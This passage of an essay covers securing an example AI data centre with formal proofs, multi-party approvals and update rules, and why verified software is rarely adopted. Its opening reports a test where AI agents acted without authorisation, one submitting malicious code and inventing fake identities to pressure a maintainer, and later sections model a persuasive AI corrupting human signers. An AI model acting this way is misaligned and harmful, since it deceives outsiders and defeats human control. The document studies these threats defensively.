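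AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security test in which AI agents took unauthorised action against outside people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, in July 2026, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, then created several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The attack failed only because the maintainer was vigilant and refused. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it can't yet tell whether the agent understood that its actions were real. Even so, claim 7 has to withstand this kind of attack.

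Attackers don't always need such skill. Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, describes a caller who used his own voice to trick a customer support agent at the Dutch phone company Odido into giving away login details. He stole data on more than six million people.

### Two signatures out of three

The usual defence is to require several approvals. Suppose that three people hold keys, that any two of them can approve a program, and that an attacker corrupts each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that it corrupts at least two is

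3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7%. The site's own rule, which requires both of two parties, would fail 0.25% of the time. At 46%, the AI's success rate in the study by Gressel and colleagues, the two-out-of-three rule would fail 44% of the time. Above 50%, it would be worse than relying on a single signer.

If one attacker works on all three signers, their decisions are no longer independent. Suppose it has a 4% chance of finding an approach that works on all three, such as a perfect imitation of the operator's chief executive. Otherwise, it has about a 1% chance of corrupting each signer. Each signer still gives in 5% of the time, so testing them one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. But the rule now fails about 4% of the time, more than five times as often as before.

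The signers may also influence one another. Suppose the attacker approaches them in turn, with a 5% chance of persuading each one until someone gives in. It can then point to that approval, which raises its chance with each remaining signer to 50%. The rule then fails 6.1% of the time, more often than a single signer would. To prevent this, each signer should decide before learning what the others decided.

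An attacker who compromises equipment that all the signers share can deceive any number of them. In 2025 hackers robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required at least three people to sign each transfer. NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that the attackers tampered with the web page the signers used, so the signers handed over control of the wallet while thinking they were approving a routine internal transfer. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attack began when a developer at the company that supplied the page fell for a social engineering attack. Deceiving one person outside Bybit was enough to obtain all the signatures. The signers could have checked the full details on a separate hardware device, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they did not. At the example site, each party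 should calculate a program's fingerprint on its own equipment, bought from a different supplier than the others use.

### Rules that nobody can override

Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts would replace this kind of discretion with fixed rules. For example, the site's modules could hold an unchangeable list of approved programs.

A mistake in such a list would be dangerous. If one of the approved programs turned out to let customers run their own code, the modules would go on accepting it even if everyone at the site knew about the problem. Similarly, WPA2 would have stayed broken if nobody had been able to change its rules. People also find ways around strict controls. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000.

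A compromise is to let people override the rules only to stop a program, never to start one. The site's hand-operated power switches already work this way. At a hospital or on a power grid, however, somebody has to be able to override the rules to keep things running, and an attacker will try to persuade that person.

### Who may change the system

Every proof covers one version of a system, so anyone who can replace the software or the specification can change what the site guarantees. Updates should be harder to approve than programs, because a malicious update lasts until somebody removes it, while an authorisation obtained by deception expires in ten minutes.

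Repairs need proofs too. The organisation behind the Wi-Fi standard adopted a fix for WPA2 that differed slightly from the one Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested. They got around it by letting a device install a new key for group messages and then tricking it into reinstalling an older one. In 2020, Cremers and colleagues finally proved that a later set of fixes was sufficient in a detailed model of the protocol. The work took around 12 person-months.

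The site's operator has to choose who approves an update, how long everyone waits before it takes effect, and what engineers must prove again. These are reasonable choices:

| Change | Approval | Delay | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code, same specification | Both parties | One week | The module's proof checker must accept a proof for the new code |
| New specification, proof checker or master keys | Five of seven independent organisations | 60 days | Two teams recheck every proof that relies on the changed part |
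| Emergency stop | Either party | None | None |

For new code, a sound proof checker stops even two corrupt parties from installing anything that breaks the specification. The module must also refuse any version older than its current one, because an old version with a known flaw may still have valid signatures and a valid proof.

No checker can decide whether a new specification is a good one, so changing the specification needs more people and more time. A delay lets outsiders study the proposal and may let the effects of persuasion fade. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But a sixty-day delay is much shorter, and an attacker could keep talking to the organisations throughout.

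If somebody finds a serious flaw in the specification, either party can stop the accelerators while the organisations consider a repair. The site could be idle for two months. Its owners would want a shorter delay, and an attacker who had saved up several flaws could reveal them one at a time to increase the pressure to shorten it.

### An illustrative audit of the example site

Some assumptions will always remain, and the operator needs evidence for them from sources that don't all fail for the same reason. For example, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks for international agreements on AI.

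The illustrative audit below supposes that the fictional site's engineers have finished all their proofs, which nobody has done for a real data centre.

| Claim | What is proved | What is assumed | Evidence for the assumption | Who could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checking software | It approves a program only with two valid, recent authorisations | The specification and processor model are right | Two independently written specifications; tests on the real processor | An AI that helped to write the specification; the processor's maker |
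| 2. Authorisations | Forging a one-time tag is almost impossible, even with unlimited computing power | Keys are random, secret and never reused | Checks on the random source; sealed deliveries | A courier; somebody who restores an old backup |
| 3. Chip | The module's digital signals don't reveal its keys | Heat, power use and radio emission reveal very little | Laboratory measurements of sample modules | Somebody with a receiver near the module |
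| 4. Power | Opening any hand switch cuts the supply; the relay blocks the damaging commands that engineers listed | No wire bypasses the breaker, which isn't stuck; the list is complete | Wiring inspections; regular test trips | An electrician; an attacker with a new way to cause damage |
| 5. Manufacture | The approved layout matches the verified circuit | The delivered chips match the layout | Microscope inspection of a random sample | The factory; the shipping company |
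| 6. Coverage | The register never loses an entry | Every accelerator on site is in the register | Searches of the building; power measurements | An installer who hides a small group of chips |
| 7. People and updates | No update takes effect without the required approvals and proof | Attackers can't corrupt enough signers at once | Background checks; practice attacks on the signers | A persuasive AI; the supplier of equipment that the signers share |

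If the assumptions in each of the seven rows had a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one row failed would be at most 7%, whether or not the failures were related. But nobody can measure row 7's chance of failing against an attacker more persuasive than any person.

Several rows could also fail for the same reason. A maintenance company with access to the machine room could hide a radio receiver beside a module, run a wire around the breaker and install unlisted accelerators. That would defeat claims 3, 4 and 6 together, although claim 4 is supposed to protect the site when the others fail. The operator should therefore hire a separate company to maintain the power switches and give that company no access to other equipment.

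## Why no such defence is in use

Nobody has completed an audit like that one for a real site, but engineers know how to prove useful things about real products, and people rely on proved components every day in trains, web browsers and elsewhere. The reasons nobody has a complete defence involve who would pay for it, what equipment it would run on and what the law requires.

### Proved components in everyday use

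| Component | Where people use it | What the proof shows | Attacker in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | A few safety-critical products | Programs change only what their capabilities allow | Controls other software on the same processor |
| CompCert compiler | A few safety-critical products | The machine code does what the C source says | None |
| HACL\* cryptography | The Firefox browser | Results are correct, and the steps taken don't depend on secrets | Sends any input and observes those steps |
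| Nitro Isolation Engine | Amazon's Graviton5 servers | Virtual machines can't interfere with one another | Controls a customer's virtual machine |
| Train control software | Line 14 of the Paris metro | The software obeys its safety rules | None |

Two of these proofs assume no attacker. Line 14 opened in 1998 with driverless trains. Its engineers wrote about 115,000 lines in a specification language called B, proved that each step of the design kept the safety rules, and translated the result into 86,000 lines of ordinary code. Later testing found no errors in the proved software. The engineers were guarding against design mistakes and failing hardware, so the proof does not protect against somebody replacing the program. CompCert's proof guards against a faulty compiler. One company that uses CompCert makes emergency diesel generators for nuclear power stations, and the proof does not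 cover who can send those generators commands.

The other three proofs do account for a hostile party, but each covers only one component. For example, an attacker who controlled the building's electricity or the accelerators' firmware would not need to break the component that Amazon's proof covers.

Proposals for much more secure data centres still describe them as something to build, which suggests that no operator already has a proof for its whole site. RAND's proposal would have proofs for only some parts and is meant to stop leading states, not an AI of unlimited skill. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends building a "fully verifiable data center". This seems to mean one where outsiders can check what the machines are doing, which is a different aim from proving that nobody can take them over.

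### The Orange Book and the VAX security kernel

The US government tried to create a market for proved security in the 1980s. In 1983 the Department of Defense published criteria, known as the Orange Book, for grading computer systems from D up to A1. To earn an A1, a maker had to write a mathematical model of its security rules and a formal specification of the system, then prove that the specification obeyed the rules. The maker needed only an informal argument that the code matched the specification, so an A1 certificate guaranteed less than seL4's theorems do.

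Only a handful of products earned one. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the world's largest computer makers, spent most of the decade on a candidate called the VAX security kernel, an early hypervisor. More than 25 years before Spectre, its designers made the computer's clocks deliberately imprecise so that programs could not pass secrets through small differences in timing.

Digital cancelled the product in 1990, when customers were already testing it, because it expected too few sales. US export controls on highly secure systems had further reduced the foreign market. Evaluations also took years, and each certificate applied to one version of a system on particular hardware, so certified products were often out of date.

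An international scheme called the Common Criteria later replaced the Orange Book. Its top grade, EAL7, also requires a formally verified design, and the few products that have reached it tend to be very simple. One is a data diode from the Dutch company Fox-IT, the kind of device the example site's substation would use. Since 2014, countries in the scheme have had to accept one another's certificates only if they are for EAL2 or below, or if they show that a product meets requirements agreed for its type. A maker that pays for EAL7 certification in one country can't count on others to recognise it.

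### What proofs used to cost

Cost is the usual explanation for the failure of this market. Wayne (2019), in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, calls this roughly true but thinks it doesn't explain much. He describes the specialists as "a few tiny bands foraging in the Steppe", who use the same terms in different ways. A company that wanted a proof therefore had trouble both finding and paying people to write one.

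*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on practical barriers, estimates how the cost grows with the size of a program. The limited data suggest that the effort is proportional to the length of the proof, that the length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification, and that the specification grows in proportion to the code. With seL4 as the reference (20 person-years for about 10,000 lines), a program of n lines would need

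20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years.

A program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. Linux has about 40 million lines, for which the same formula gives 128 million person-years, even if it starts from the 8 person-years that the seL4 team estimated for a second attempt.

These figures are very rough because the formula relies on a single project, but they show why engineers prefer small cores. Ten separate parts of 10,000 lines each would take 200 person-years in total, a tenth of what one program of 100,000 lines would take, provided somebody can also prove that the parts fit together.

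### Buyers who can't tell, and makers who don't pay

Manufacturers have little reason to pay for even a cheap proof unless they earn something from it. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson compared the software market to the used-car market described by the economist George Akerlof. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they won't pay extra for a good one, and the sellers of good cars leave the market. Suppose one maker of protective relays spends an extra $200 per device on proofs while its rival only prints "secure" on the box. A power company that can't tell the difference will buy the rival's cheaper relay.

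A proof should help here, because a buyer can run the proof checker instead of trusting the maker. But the buyer must also understand the specification. It took specialists to notice that the proof of one Cryspen module was incomplete, and many power companies don't employ such specialists.

The maker also bears little of the loss when its product fails. Suppose $5 million spent on proofs would save a relay maker's customers $50 million in expected losses, but save the maker only $1 million in lost sales and repairs. Society would gain about ten times what the proofs cost, but the maker would lose $4 million by paying for them. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* suggests that charities should pay to secure closed products whose makers lack the incentive. One of its examples is SCADA systems, the software that operators use to monitor and control power grids and factories.

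Open-source software has a related problem. Every user of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, would benefit from a proof that it is secure, but its maintainers would have to do most of the work.

Even when verified software exists, people do not always adopt it. Researchers worked for ten years on miTLS, a verified alternative to OpenSSL. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that few people use it, partly because programs written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to work with it. CompCert, a verified compiler, can produce slower programs than ordinary compilers because nobody has verified some of the optimisations those compilers use. Mozilla found the verified cryptography library HACL\* harder to adopt because its automatically generated code did not match Firefox's style conventions.

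Poland's wind and solar farms are a more worrying example, because some of their equipment had firmware checks that nobody had switched on.

### Equipment that lasts for decades

Large transformers commonly stay in service for 30 or 40 years, and many digital relays for about 20. If a power company replaces a twentieth of its relays each year, and every new relay from 2027 comes with a security proof, half of its relays will still lack one in 2037, and an attacker could look for those.

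Power companies could replace relays sooner, but every replacement means planning an outage, sending a crew and testing the protection afterwards. Companies that must keep the power on are often reluctant to install even critical security patches. The example site avoids most of this problem because it is new. Its operator can buy only accelerators and relays that support the proofs, if suppliers offer them.

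### Missing models and missing specifications

To prove something about an existing program, engineers need an exact description of what its language or processor does. For much old software, nobody has written one. COBOL, a language from 1959, is still common in banks and government offices, and each vendor added its own features. Researchers who wrote a formal description in the 1990s said it covered only 40% of the language.

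Existing proofs also don't fully cover modern hardware. When several processor cores run parts of a program at once, their steps can interleave in an enormous number of ways, and researchers lack good methods even for stating some of the properties they want to prove. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, this is why seL4's multi-core version has no complete proof. The example site's management computer could run seL4 on a single core, which would be slower, but the existing proofs would still apply.

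Accelerators are particularly difficult to check. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of AI tools for checking hardware, lists accelerator-specific abstractions among the unsolved problems. These are simplified descriptions of an accelerator that keep only the details that matter for security. The survey's own case study is deliberately limited to one module of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design. This module receives and forwards requests to change the accelerator's settings, so it is a natural place to block unauthorised requests.

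Often nobody has written down what the system is supposed to do, either. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, by Mike Dodds, begins by distinguishing things that are difficult from things that are merely expensive. Writing proofs was mostly expensive, but deciding what an old substation controller should do in every situation is difficult, especially if the engineers who programmed it have retired and the operators have come to depend on behaviour that nobody intended.

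### Rules that ask for procedures

Governments could require proofs, but their security rules mostly require procedures. North American power companies must follow the NERC CIP standards, which include rules on staff training, access lists and incident response plans. Companies must also assess new security patches for their more important systems at least every 35 days. A company could follow all these rules and still have a relay that an attacker could use to destroy a generator.

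IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, has four security levels. The highest is meant for attackers with sophisticated methods, extensive resources, specialist skills and strong motivation, and no level covers an attacker far more skilled than any person. A product can reach the highest level with the right features and a well-run development process, without any proof that it is secure.

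The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks. Makers must not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must fix new ones throughout a support period. The Act set September 2026 as the start date for reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and December 2027 for most other requirements. Limiting the sales ban to known vulnerabilities makes it practical to enforce, but excludes undiscovered flaws, including those that only an AI could find.

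The Act moves some of the cost back to makers through fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. New EU liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, also treat software as a product, so a maker can owe compensation for a defect even if it was not negligent. But only individuals can claim, and not for property they use solely for work, so a data centre operator could not recover its losses under these rules.

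Regulators have good reasons to prefer procedures. An inspector can check a training record in a few minutes, but a rule requiring proofs would need someone to approve a specification for every type of device. This is possible in a narrow field such as railways, where the European software standard, EN 50128, lists formal methods as "highly recommended" for the most safety-critical systems. Railways have only a few obvious kinds of disaster to prevent, and the railway is likely to be blamed if one happens.

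### How security experts rank formal verification

The study by Gekker and colleagues, which ranked formal verification ninth in importance, gave it a cost-effectiveness score of only 0.03. The top score, 2.29, went to a public collection of security guidance that the experts considered much less important. The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness as

importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1)).

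The last part of the formula divides the credit among everyone working on a problem, so a field with nine existing projects scores a tenth as much as an equally important one with none. Useful work can therefore score low because others are already doing it. Confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for model weights also scored 0.03 or less.

The importance ranking is fragile too. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society took part in the workshop, and seven other experts judged the effort. Participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted a 4 to 10 points and a 5 to 100. Formal verification averaged 35.2 points. Ten raters would produce that average if three gave it a 5, five gave it a 4 and two gave it a 3. If one of those 5s had been a 4, the average would have fallen to 26.2 and formal verification would have dropped out of the top ten.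 If one of the 4s had been a 5, it would have ranked fourth.

Some of the researchers declared a financial interest. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, whose products are closely aligned with the recommendation on formal verification, and Irregular sells security assessments to AI companies. Any bias from these interests would favour a higher ranking for formal verification. The effort ratings are probably a bigger problem, because the experts gave them before the large AI-written proofs of autumn 2026.

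### What AI has made cheaper

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* forecast that AI would speed up verification by a factor of 3 to 10 within a few years, without a major effort. Even with a tenfold speedup, verifying a program of 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs took only a few weeks and, by the lower of two published figures, run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*), 900 times the length of seL4's proof. This comparison overstates AI's progress, because "this program doesn't crash" is a much weaker property than full correctness and AI may write longer proofs than necessary. But the forecast already looks too low for the work of writing proofs.

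AI-written proofs also help with maintenance. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one formal-methods specialist working with a fleet of AI agents. It notes that when people write the proofs, they have to redo much of the work whenever the requirements change. It argues that when AI does this work, verification becomes essential to productivity, because developers could not otherwise trust code produced so quickly. The paper does not claim that other researchers would get the same results, and a specialist is more likely than most people to notice a bad specification.

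Cheaper proofs also reduce the free-rider problem. Each user of a library waits for somebody else to pay for a proof that costs millions, but when the cost is low, one organisation can pay for everyone, as Anthropic and Theorem did for libraries that other people maintain. Customers are also starting to expect such work. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) attributes the growing use of formal methods in audits to better AI tools.

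People could also use AI to rewrite old programs in languages that have verification tools, as *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests, but cautious organisations may refuse to convert whole programs.

The programming language Rust prevents most memory errors, which account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities, so moving an old program to Rust can remove many flaws without a proof. But the move doesn't guarantee that the new program makes the right decisions. To prove that it behaves like the old one, engineers would need a formal description of both languages and would have to decide which of the old program's mistakes to keep.

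A rewrite would be even harder for a power company, which usually doesn't have the source code of its relays. It would need the manufacturer's cooperation, relays with enough memory for the new program, and a planned outage to install it. Even if AI might write the program in a day, installing it could take years.

AI helps least with decisions that people have to make. It can draft a specification for a substation and point out cases the engineers forgot, but the operator, the regulator and the manufacturer still have to agree on what should happen in those cases. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* also warns that researchers need to test AI provers on messier work, including ambiguous specifications, concurrency and code that keeps changing, all of which are common in real infrastructure.

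### Public programmes

The UK government is now funding some of the missing research through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began with ideas close to those of Dalrymple and colleagues. Its revised plan is to use AI to expand mathematical modelling and formal verification, and to build secure software, hardware and "critical cyber-physical infrastructure". ARIA issued a call for cybersecurity proposals in May 2026.

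DARPA began funding verification research long before the helicopter tests. Its PROVERS programme, announced in 2023, aims to let ordinary engineers keep proofs up to date as they change their software, and TRACTOR, announced a year later, aims to translate old C programs into Rust automatically. Both address the labour costs that AI is already reducing. The Institute for Progress wants DARPA and the National Science Foundation to also set up research programmes on AI verification.

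Work on infrastructure is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the Aurora test, held a workshop on formal methods for critical infrastructure and national security systems that use AI. *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) says that formal methods could "potentially provide guaranteed boundaries" on such systems. The organisers wanted participants to identify the main challenges and produce plans with a named owner for each.
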